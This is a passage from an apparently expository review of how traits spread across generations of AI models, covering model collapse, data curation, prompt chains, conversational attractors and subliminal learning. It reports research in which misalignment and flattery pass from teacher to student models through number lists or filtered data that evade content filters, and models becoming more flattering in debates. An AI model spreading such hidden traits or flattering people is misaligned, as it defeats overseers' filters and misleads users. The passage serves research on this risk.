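The same loss of variety became well known as *model collapse* after Shumailov and colleagues (2024) published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In their language model experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it generate a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation, but much less so when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

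*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis on the mathematics of the process, summarizes their explanation. In early collapse, rare cases disappear while average performance still looks good. In late collapse, the outputs shrink to a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data. Limited samples are one cause, because they may not include rare events. Imperfect training and models too simple for the data add further errors.

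The simplest mathematical case is a bell curve. Each generation draws *n* numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to their mean and variance. The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. The numbers lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too small on average, and the expected variance is multiplied by (*n* − 1)/*n* each generation. With *n* = 100, it falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations. Genetic drift reduces the variety in a population by the same factor each generation.

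Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but Ott proves that the variance in any one lineage still shrinks to zero with probability 1. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance, so the variance shrinks in typical lineages while a few lineages with very large variance keep the average constant. This collapse occurs unless the number of samples per generation grows faster than linearly.

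The learner in these calculations has no prior. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem implies that a chain of samplers with a prior would recover the amount of variety that the prior favors. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of a pretrained model gives the chain something like a prior, but doesn't guarantee good text, because the influence of the original fine-tuning data can still fade over generations.

### What changes when old data stay in the training set

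Early theories of collapse assumed that each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) showed that the result changes if developers keep the original human data and add each new batch of model outputs to it.

Ott extends their analysis of linear regression, in which each generation fits *d* coefficients to *T* noisy examples. If new data replace old data, the expected error after *t* generations is

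*tσ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1),

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise. With 10 coefficients and 111 examples per generation, the error is 0.1*σ*² after one generation and 10*σ*² after a hundred, and it goes on growing. If data accumulate, it starts at the same level but never exceeds about 0.16*σ*². By generation *k*, the newest batch is only one part in *k* of the training set, so its errors move the model by roughly 1/*k* as much. The expected squared error therefore grows by about 1/*k*² of the original step, and these additions have a finite sum.

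Accumulation also preserves traits. In the lighthouse example with 90 examples per generation, suppose each student trains on the original data and the outputs of all earlier students. The prior lowers the expected rate from 60% to 54.5% in the first generation, and the rate then stays there. With replacement, it would fall to 24% by the tenth generation. The prior loses its influence under accumulation because its ten imaginary examples become a smaller share of the total as real ones are added. Accumulation would also preserve a bad habit in the original data, so a developer who accumulates data to avoid collapse should remove the habit from the old data as well as the new.

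Accumulation would also slow re-emergence. If the original 90 examples contained no lighthouses, the expected rate would stay at 0.5% instead of climbing back toward 5%.

### Several models that learn from each other

A model trained on web text learns from many other models, which may in turn learn from it. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent such a system as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means the second trains on the first's outputs. They define a model as collapsing if its error grows without bound relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

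They prove that the arrows alone determine which models collapse. A source is *stable* if it never changes, like a fixed supply of human data or a model that nobody retrains. If a model keeps training without direct or indirect input from a stable source, it collapses, and so does every model downstream of it. All other models do not collapse, even if they train only on synthetic data.

In one of their examples, three models train only on each other's outputs, and a fourth trains on a mixture of human data and text from one of the three. The fourth model also collapses, even if most of its data are human. In another example, four models learn from a fifth that is never retrained, and none of them collapses. If the fifth model starts to learn from one of the four, all five collapse, even though one of the four also trains on human data.

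The theorem assumes that every arrow supplies at least some fixed share of the recipient's data in every round, and it describes what happens after unlimited retraining. The proof covers linear regression and a broad class of other statistical estimators, but not language models as companies train them. The theorem also concerns overall error rather than particular traits. A teacher that nobody retrains counts as stable even if it has an odd habit, so a network could avoid collapse and still keep passing the habit to new students.

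### Selection between generations

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They keep the answers that score well, and users repost the ones they like. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren et al., 2024) applies iterated learning to language models and argues that repeated learning can amplify small biases in a model's prior, and that filtering the data between generations can steer the outcome.

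Ferbach and colleagues (2024) analyzed filtering in detail in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, a curator looks at *K* answers and keeps one of them, choosing each with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. The next model learns the distribution of the answers that the curator kept. When *K* = 2 and curators prefer an answer with a certain trait 60% of the time over one without it, the trait's share *p* changes to

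*p*′ = *p* + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*).

This equation has the same form as the one for competing replicators in Henrich and Boyd's Moon model. A trait that starts at 1% reaches 6% after ten generations and passes 50% after 25. A trait that starts at exactly zero stays at zero.

Together, selection and the prior can bring a deleted trait back far above its prior rate, which neither can do alone. Suppose that curators with this 60% preference choose the 90 training examples in each generation of the lighthouse lineage. Ignoring chance, a trait deleted to zero returns to about 7% after ten generations and eventually levels off at 50%, ten times its prior rate. The prior reintroduces a few lighthouses, and the curators' choices increase their share. The 5% cap on re-emergence therefore applies only when nobody selects the data, and a habit that comes back far above its prior rate is a reason to look for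 a reward or filter that favors it.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, extend this model to two curators, an owner who selects the training data and a public that decides which outputs to share. They find three long-run regimes:

- If the owner and the public have the same favorite answers, the model ends up producing only those.
- If their favorites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive.
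- If they have no favorites in common, the model produces only the owner's favorites, and among these the ones that the public likes best.

In all three, the surviving answers keep their relative proportions from the first model. So curation can erase every trait that affects the reward and still leave a neutral detail, such as the color of the lighthouse, as common among the surviving answers as it was at the start. Lineages under the same curators would converge on the traits the curators care about but could still differ in everything else.

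Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two curators' favorites differ, no process of this kind can simultaneously preserve what each side alone prefers, give both sides equal influence, and make the outcome independent of the first model. The owner's advantage depends partly on the paper's assumptions that each new model matches the owner's selection exactly and that the public can choose only from what that model produces.

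The researchers tested the theory by repeatedly fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with curators who preferred sentences of certain lengths. When the owner and the public both wanted four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When the public wanted five or six words and the owner wanted fewer, the average settled at around four. This is weaker evidence for the owner's dominance than it seems, because the paper gives the owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and only the second range includes four.

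### How far language models meet the assumptions

Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can be seen as a search for the most probable hypothesis. This would make language models maximizers, but a student still wouldn't always adopt its teacher's most common behavior, because a network's hypothesis is a whole set of weights, and one set of weights can produce lighthouses in 60% of answers. Networks also calculate probabilities from numbers on a logarithmic scale. If a learner with a beta prior chooses the most probable rate on the log-odds scale, its estimate is (*x* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*), the same as before. The lighthouse calculation could therefore be roughly right for a maximizer too if a network's tendencies resemble a beta prior, though the theory doesn't show that they do.

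The theorem also requires every learner to have the same prior. Restarted lineages meet this condition if the training method stays the same. Continued lineages do not, and their pull toward the original base model may weaken over time, much as it does when data accumulate.

Another assumption is that learners know how their teachers produce data. Developers often violate this assumption by sampling text at a *temperature* below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely, while the student treats the text as if it were sampled at temperature 1. If a teacher chooses between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.8 changes them to about 62% and 38%. A student that learns these new probabilities exactly and generates text at the same temperature will sharpen them again. After ten generations, the more common word has a probability of about 98%, although neither the prior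 nor any curator favors it.

Chains with one teacher per generation resemble deliberate distillation more than training on web text. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) simulates samplers who each hear three utterances and whose prior gives one of two languages 60%. If all three utterances come from one speaker, the favored language's share of the population converges to 60%, as the theorem predicts. If they come from different speakers, its share rises to about 98% if it starts above roughly 45%, and otherwise the other language takes over. These learners have to choose a single language even when they hear both, and Smith suggests that learners who recognized the mixture might converge to the prior. A language model can learn a mixture, so its behavior may be less extreme.

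The models also assume that a trait is visible in the data that transmit it, so they leave out subliminal learning. A separate theorem about students that share their teacher's initial weights offers an explanation for it.

An experimenter can estimate *w* and *m* from training runs, even though nobody can read a language model's prior directly from its weights. The experimenter trains several students from the same base on data with different rates of a trait, then plots each student's rate against its teacher's. If the points lie on a straight line, its slope is *w*, and *m* is the rate at which the student's and teacher's rates are equal. A curve would mean the simple formula doesn't hold, perhaps because there is more than one attractor.

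High values of *w* are hard to measure in this way. If *w* is 0.99, a teacher with a rate of 60% has a student with an expected rate of 59.45%, and reliably distinguishing this from perfect copying would take more than 30,000 answers. After ten generations, the expected rate has fallen by about 5 percentage points, which is one reason to retrain language models for ten generations instead of one. But with 990 examples per generation, chance alone typically moves a lineage's rate by about as much in that time, so the experimenter would need to average many lineages.

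## Drift in chains of prompts without retraining

Retraining a language model for ten generations is slow and expensive. A cheaper way to look for attraction is to keep the weights fixed and pass text from one model call to the next, giving each call only an instruction and the previous call's output. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced this design, the *transmission chain*, in 1932 for experiments with people.

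The model's weights don't change during the chain, so the model that writes the fiftieth text is the same one that wrote the first. If chains with very different starting texts end up alike, the cause must be a tendency the model already had, combined with the instruction. The similarity can't come from earlier rounds of training in the chain, because there are none, or from a filter, unless someone selects among the outputs.

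### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 calls with six models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Each chain started from one of 20 texts written by people and used one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of model, text and instruction, or 1,800 in total. Software measured each text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs) and length.

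For every combination of model, instruction and property, the researchers fitted a straight line:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

The attractor's *position* is the value that the line leaves unchanged, *I*/(1 − *s*), and its *strength* is 1 − *s*. At a strength of 0, the initial differences between texts remain in full, while at 1 the initial value doesn't affect the final one. If *I* is 8 and *s* is 0.2 for difficulty, the attractor is at 10 and has a strength of 0.8. A text that starts at 20 should then end at 12, and one that starts at 5 should end at 9.

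The beta-prior model relates a child's rate to its parent's by a line of the same form, but here the line spans 50 steps rather than one. If every step had the same effect, a strength of 0.8 would mean each step removed only about 3% of the remaining distance. A test of single outputs could easily miss a change that small.

Of the three instructions, "continue" led to the strongest attraction, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase", probably because they preserve different amounts of the source. A rephrasing has to keep the content, but a continuation can introduce new content, and the next call sees only the continuation. In a further experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed, more freedom again led to stronger attraction.

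Toxicity had stronger attractors than length, positivity or difficulty, and soon fell to almost zero. Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B. A single output could also fail to show which model would be less toxic later in the chain. Under the "take inspiration" instruction, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama-3-8B's were much less toxic.

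All 72 combinations had an attractor by this definition, but that is weaker evidence of attraction than it sounds. Strength is high whenever the final values don't depend on the initial ones, even if the final values are scattered at random. The fitted straight line also has only one fixed point, so it can identify only one attractor. With the two Llama models, positivity split into two clusters, and the estimated attractor may lie between them, where few texts end up. The narrow peak at zero toxicity is much better evidence of attraction.

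Perez and colleagues also compared two fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved the attractors toward shorter and more difficult texts. It also seemed to strengthen the pull toward low toxicity, without moving that attractor much. Drift in a prompt chain therefore reflects both pretraining and fine-tuning, and later training can change where the chain ends.

### Using a chain to read out a prior

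Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, designed a chain that, by the theorem about samplers, should end at the model's prior. In one task, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his total lifespan. A program then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made a new prediction for a man of that age. They used the final predictions from 100 chains of 12 steps to estimate GPT-4's prior for men's lifespans, before any information about a particular man.

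In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of landing heads. The program used that estimate to generate ten more flips for it to judge. The chains started with chances of 30%, 50% or 70%, but most ended near 0% or 100%. Chains of people show the same pattern, so GPT-4 seems to share the human expectation that one outcome will dominate.

The researchers tested one of the recovered priors on separate questions about how strongly a protein affects a gene. For proteins that switch the gene on, predictions based on the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treated all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch it off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior's typical error was slightly larger than the other prior's. These small gains give the method only modest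 support.

The method also assumes that GPT-4 responds to a prompt roughly as a Bayesian sampler would. Perez and colleagues avoid this assumption by measuring only how the texts change along the chain, but the attractors they find depend on both the model and the instruction. For example, the same model wrote more positive texts when asked to continue a text or take inspiration from it than when asked to rephrase it.

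### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

A chain can also settle into a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences, then paraphrase the paraphrases, for 15 rounds. Each new version tended to resemble the one from two rounds before. For example, a sentence about the US Senate filibuster alternated between calling it a "safeguard" and a "protection".

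The score for two-step cycles is 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart, so an exact cycle scores 1. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. The cycles persisted at higher temperatures, with different prompts and even when the model changed between rounds. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after each round barely weakened them.

The task itself explains much of the pattern. A paraphrase has to differ from its source but keep the meaning, so the original text is also a good paraphrase of its paraphrase. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps. Their sampling method also contributed. In the main experiments, they generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable, which is a form of filtering. The cycles weakened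 when they chose a candidate at random instead.

The cycle persisted when different models took turns, so Wang and colleagues conclude that many models tend toward the same forms of wording. While the wording settled into a pattern, the sentence kept its meaning and was still about the filibuster. One chain can therefore show attraction in wording and faithful transmission in meaning.

### Debates between models

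When two models talk to each other, each call usually includes the whole conversation so far, not only the last message. Models tend to repeat what is already in their context, so a phrase that came up by chance can take over the conversation. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes conversations that began from 50 different sentences. Within 25 turns, 35 of them had become loops in which both models repeated each other's last message. Such a loop may preserve a phrase that came up by chance, so it doesn't by itself show that models tend toward a particular behavior. Showing that requires separate conversations to end in similar ways.

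Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested for drift with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. One speaker supported a statement and the other opposed it. The speakers were either copies of the same model (*self-play*) or different models (*mixed play*). The researchers converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and subtracted the average for the topic. They treated a model's final messages as its endpoints.

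To measure whether a model had its own region, or *basin*, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance from its self-play endpoints to those of the nearest other model and divided it by the average squared distance of its own endpoints from their center. They interpret any score above 1 as a sign of separation. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

That threshold is too low. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the sum of both groups' spreads and the squared distance between their centers. The score therefore cannot fall below 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

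Other results are better evidence that models have their own endpoints. The self-play debates started in a shared region and then moved apart by model. They also did so when both speakers had a neutral role, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. Grades from a separate model also showed distinct habits in the messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the others, with an average score of 0.33 out of 1, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Grok 4.1 agreed least and rebutted most.

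In mixed play, the two speakers' endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than in self-play. Some of this closeness is expected because the last two messages of a conversation usually discuss the same points. The reduction in distance ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

Partners also influenced each other unequally. Ko and Geiping define a model's *pull* as 0 if it ends where it would in self-play, and 1 if it moves the full distance to its partner's self-play endpoint. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull (0.266) and GPT-4.1 nano the highest (0.665). However, the listed pairings match GPT-4.1 nano only with GPT-4o mini. When Claude Haiku debated Nemotron, Nemotron's pull was 0.538 higher than Claude Haiku's. When Claude Haiku debated Qwen 3.5, the two models' pulls differed by only 0.042.

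These figures probably overstate the partner's influence. If a model's self-play debate on some topic happened to end in an unusual place, its next debate would tend to end closer to its usual one, and part of that change would count as movement toward the partner. Models also moved in directions unrelated to the partner's endpoint, by about 0.8 of the distance between the two self-play endpoints, so a mixed debate is not just a blend of two styles.

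The grades for particular habits, which don't depend on this geometry, also suggest that models influence each other unequally. Models commented on the conversation more when their partner was Claude Haiku, and became more flattering when it was Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5. Opinions followed a different pattern from style. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models drifted toward neutral positions whichever side they had to defend, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

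### The "spiritual bliss" endpoint

The best-known conversational attractor appeared when Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them almost no instructions. Anthropic reported in the model's 2025 system card (a report on its testing) that the conversations nearly always turned to consciousness, then to mutual gratitude, and finally to spiritual poetry, emoji or silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

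The company calls this endpoint a "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it did not train the model to do this. The endpoint also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role. It depends partly on forcing the models to continue, because when the two copies could end the conversation, they typically did so after about seven turns, before any spiritual content appeared.

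In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that repetition amplifies a small bias. If each message is slightly warmer and more spiritual than the one it answers, the conversation can end up far from its original tone.

Later Claude models end their self-conversations differently, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which reports 200 such conversations for each of several models. Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended in bliss 32% of the time, but this ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 most often declined into exchanges of single emoji. More than half of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a circular discussion of why the conversation could not end. Claude Haiku 4.5 talked about the conversation itself in half of its runs, a habit Ko and Geiping also found in debates with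 quite different prompts.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had two copies of the same model exchange 60 messages. They told both copies that they were AI agents with complete freedom to explore any topic, and opened each conversation with "Hello!" They tested models from several developers and ran five conversations per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigned each transcript to one of six phases, the last two of which count as bliss.

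| Model | Usual result | Subject or wording late in an example |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bliss | Gratitude and "peaceful silence" |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Bliss | Both copies write only "Presence" |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Bliss | "We met." |
| Qwen3 235B | Bliss | "Forever in the quiet." |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Earlier phases | Whether it can know its own nature |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Earlier phases | How to lay out a PDF |
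| Grok 4.3 | Earlier phases | An endless imaginary lawsuit |

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding of no bliss in the 4.5 generation. Different definitions may explain this. Anthropic describes the bliss ending as long runs of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues count quiet, meditative prose as well. They also used a different prompt, which encouraged the models to engage "authentically". Whether a model is said to have this attractor therefore depends partly on the prompt and on how researchers define the attractor.

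Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano were also the two models whose conversations differed most from one run to the next. Grok's lawsuit may therefore be a topic that came up in one run and persisted, rather than one its conversations regularly return to. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026) describes two copies of GPT-5.2 that spent a conversation drafting versions of a "Growth Contract", which may also be specific to that run. The post reports that this model generally tends to build things, so its subjects may vary while the type of activity stays the same.

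Language models do not all drift toward a single endpoint, and even one model can have several. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the bliss endpoint comes from the dynamics of dialogue itself rather than from any particular model or prompt, but their own results count against this. Three of the seven models mostly stayed out of it under the same instructions. The opening also mattered. All five of DeepSeek V4 Flash's conversations that began with "Hello!" reached bliss, but none of the three that began with an arithmetic problem did.

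It is harder to explain why models from four developers reach a similar endpoint. They may have learned similar associations from the same web text, or developers may have fine-tuned them to be warm and agreeable in similar ways. They may also have picked up the habit by training on each other's outputs. Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge that their models share "distillation ancestry", and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of training on Claude's outputs. Prompt chains test only finished models, so they cannot show whether the models acquired the habit from each other.

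Comparing successive versions of one model can show when in training an endpoint appeared. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader measured repetition by how much a file-compression program could shrink each set of conversations. For the open model Olmo 3 32B, conversations from versions at the supervised fine-tuning stage shrank by factors of 17 to 54, but those from later stages shrank by only 15 to 17. The post suggests that long conversations may weaken a model's assistant behavior and return it to the habits of its base model. The figures fit that idea, but they measure only repetition, not its cause.

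### From context to weights

A model that drifts toward bliss in conversation won't necessarily do so when developers retrain it on its own outputs. One reason is that the training data may never contain the behavior. If the bliss appears only after dozens of messages between two copies of the model, a dataset of single answers to ordinary questions will include little of it. Each new student would start with a slight bias toward warmth, as its teacher did, but would not be trained on the later stages of the conversation.

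A telephone chain also passes on only one text at each step, while a round of retraining may use thousands. A prior matters less as the learner sees more data, so prompt chains may make a model's existing tendencies look much stronger than they would be in a lineage of retrained models.

Retraining can also change the attractor. In a telephone chain, the instruction and the weights stay fixed, so the attractor is the same at every step. In a continued lineage, each round changes the weights, and the comparison of models before and after fine-tuning showed that training can alter both the position and the strength of an attractor. A lineage trained on bliss-like text might become more mystical with each round, or it might settle at the level it learned in the first round.

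## Traits passed through unrelated data in one round of training

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up its teacher's preference even when that preference has been deleted from the training data and the data is only lists of numbers. The same student favors owls after training on one teacher's numbers and cats after training on another's, so its own tendencies can't explain the difference. Subliminal learning is therefore some of the best evidence that models copy traits from each other, although the copying is inexact and depends heavily on which model does the learning.

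### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, discovered the effect. Their best-known experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and had five steps:

1. They made a teacher by giving the model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's messages) saying that it loved owls and thought about them all the time.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
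3. A filter threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
5. They asked this student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways.

The student named its teacher's favorite animal over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A second student, also trained on number lists but from a teacher with no favorite, named that animal 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the increase. The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and with teachers that wrote code instead of numbers.

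Cloud and colleagues then looked for hints of the preference that the filter might have missed. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably detected the trait.

Harmful behavior can pass to a student in the same way. In this experiment, fine-tuning on insecure code had made the teacher broadly misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers to many kinds of questions. The teacher wrote number lists, and the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still became misaligned. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. The student again became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. A filter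 like the one DeepSeek-AI used for R1's training examples would not have stopped this transfer.

In the most informative control, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student built on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a hidden meaning that any model could pick up, both students should have changed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights. The 2026 *Nature* version of the study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, loosens the condition slightly, requiring base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched". By that wording, two base models with different initial weights could qualify if they behaved alike.

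### Why a small step moves the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of training on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the inputs are. This theorem helps explain the role of the shared base.

To see why, call the shared weights *θ*₀ and suppose that learning the trait moved the teacher to *θ*₀ + *Δ*, where *Δ* is a small change. On some input, such as a list of numbers, the teacher's outputs change by about *JΔ*. The matrix *J* records how strongly each weight affects each output. The student is still at *θ*₀, so *JΔ* is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. A training step that reduces the squared gap changes the student's weights by

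*ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*,

where *η* is a small step size. The dot product of this change with *Δ* shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

*Δ* · *ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ* = *η*‖*JΔ*‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves closer unless the teacher's change has no effect on the teacher's outputs for that input. If the teacher learned the trait through a small training step, then *Δ* is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, and any movement partly along it strengthens the trait in the student too. The argument holds even if the input has no connection with owls.

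The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher. The gap between the two models' outputs then includes every difference between their base models, and the student has a different *J*, so a step that closes the gap may not move the student toward the teacher's trait.

The theorem guarantees movement toward the teacher, but not an accurate copy. In a model with only two weights, for example, the output on number lists might be the first weight plus twice the second. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait by raising the first weight by 1, which raised the output by 1. A student trained until its output matches will raise the first weight by only 0.2, a fifth of the teacher's change, and the second by 0.4, though the teacher never changed it. If the data also included prompts on which the output was the first weight minus the second, only the teacher's exact change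 would match its output on both kinds of prompt. More varied data can therefore make the copy more accurate.

In a toy experiment, Cloud and colleagues found that a student network could learn to classify handwritten digits by training only on images of random noise. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the setup. A teacher network learns to recognize digits but also has extra outputs that nobody trains. These outputs change anyway because they share most of the network with the digit outputs. A student with the same initial weights as the teacher then learns to match only the extra outputs on the noise images.

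The theorem covers only the first training step, and real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that as a teacher moves further from the starting point it shares with the student, its outputs give a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence from the digit experiment that later steps can also move the student toward the trait.

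The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because the owl teacher had the same weights as the base model and differed only in its prompt. The theorem applies only if the prompt acts roughly like a small change in the weights.

### How a preference for owls could affect numbers

*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) starts from a bottleneck at the end of a language model, which calculates probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens from only a few thousand internal numbers. The probabilities therefore can't all vary independently, and raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". Zur and colleagues call such tokens *entangled*. A teacher that prefers owls would write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would become slightly more likely to say "owl".

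Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" as its favorite animal from 1% to 90%. Most animals' entangled numbers were also unusually common in the lists from teachers that preferred those animals. When the researchers stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from choosing any token with a probability below 5%, the rate at which its students picked the owl fell from 60% to about 28%. Rare tokens therefore contribute to the transfer, but much of it still occurred without them.

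Shuffling all the numbers across a teacher's answers preserves their frequencies, but it sharply reduced the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). This suggests that entangled numbers aren't the whole explanation, because if they were, the order of the numbers wouldn't matter. The paper's own experiments used smaller models and replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw that matched only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in the Pythia models tested, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models. How much frequencies matter seems to depend on the model.

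Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked for the signal at particular positions in the text. In most positions, a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats would choose the same next token. They call the few tokens where the choices would differ *divergence tokens*. For example, after "412, 5" the owl teacher might continue with a 7 and the cat teacher with a 3. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that leaving these tokens out of the student's training eliminated the effect. This shows where the signal is but doesn't explain how training on these tokens makes a model favor owls.

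*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that students pick up a teacher's trait by learning a *steering vector*. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that can push the model's behavior in a particular direction when added to the activations. The researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations under an animal-loving system prompt and under a neutral one. Adding this average to the activations largely reproduced the prompt's effect. Students trained on numbers the teacher generated had learned a similar vector.

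They also tested whether the vector caused the transmission. When they removed it from a teacher but left the system prompt in place, the teacher's numbers transmitted almost nothing. When they added it to a model without the prompt, the numbers transmitted the preference. Undoing the student's change along the learned vector removed more than half of the acquired behavior. This supplies the link missing from the theorem, because a student can imitate a prompt that works like a fixed addition to the activations by changing its weights.

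The account also predicts which preferences a student will learn. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn the preferences whose vectors worked well when added directly to the model (a correlation of 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect when added, and students did not learn those preferences. But in Pythia, Tang and colleagues could no longer detect this relationship after controlling for the strength of the teacher's own preference. Blank and colleagues also say that a single vector doesn't explain the whole effect.

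The fourth account ignores the inside of the network. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, assume that the logarithm of a response's probability is approximately a product of two vectors:

log *P*(*r* | *s*, *p*) ≈ *φ*(*s*) · *ψ*(*p*, *r*).

The vector *φ*(*s*) represents the behavior that the system prompt *s* calls for, and *ψ*(*p*, *r*) represents a training example made up of the user's request *p* and the response *r*. *Log-linearity* means that switching from no system prompt to the owl prompt moves the model in one fixed direction, *φ*(owl) − *φ*(none). Every training example points slightly along that direction or slightly against it. Fine-tuning on many examples that point along it makes the model behave as if it had the owl prompt.

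The owl teacher wrote its lists of numbers while given the owl prompt, so the lists are, on average, slightly more probable with the prompt than without it. The difference may be tiny for each list, but it accumulates. If the prompt raises the log-probability of a list by 0.01 on average, the total difference over 10,000 lists is about 100, while chance would typically change that total by only about 14.

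The argument doesn't depend on who wrote the examples, so Aden-Ali and colleagues developed a method that needs no teacher-written text. For each pair in an ordinary dataset of preferred and rejected answers, they calculated how much more a teacher would favor the preferred answer when given a chosen system prompt. They trained students only on the pairs with the largest increases. When the prompt was to answer in Spanish, the student answered in Spanish even though the selected pairs contained no Spanish.

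### Does the student need the teacher's base?

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that its selected datasets work on models with different architectures. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), selected preference data also passed two more worrying traits, flattery and misalignment, to several different student models. Number lists, by contrast, rarely have much effect when the teacher and student have different base models.

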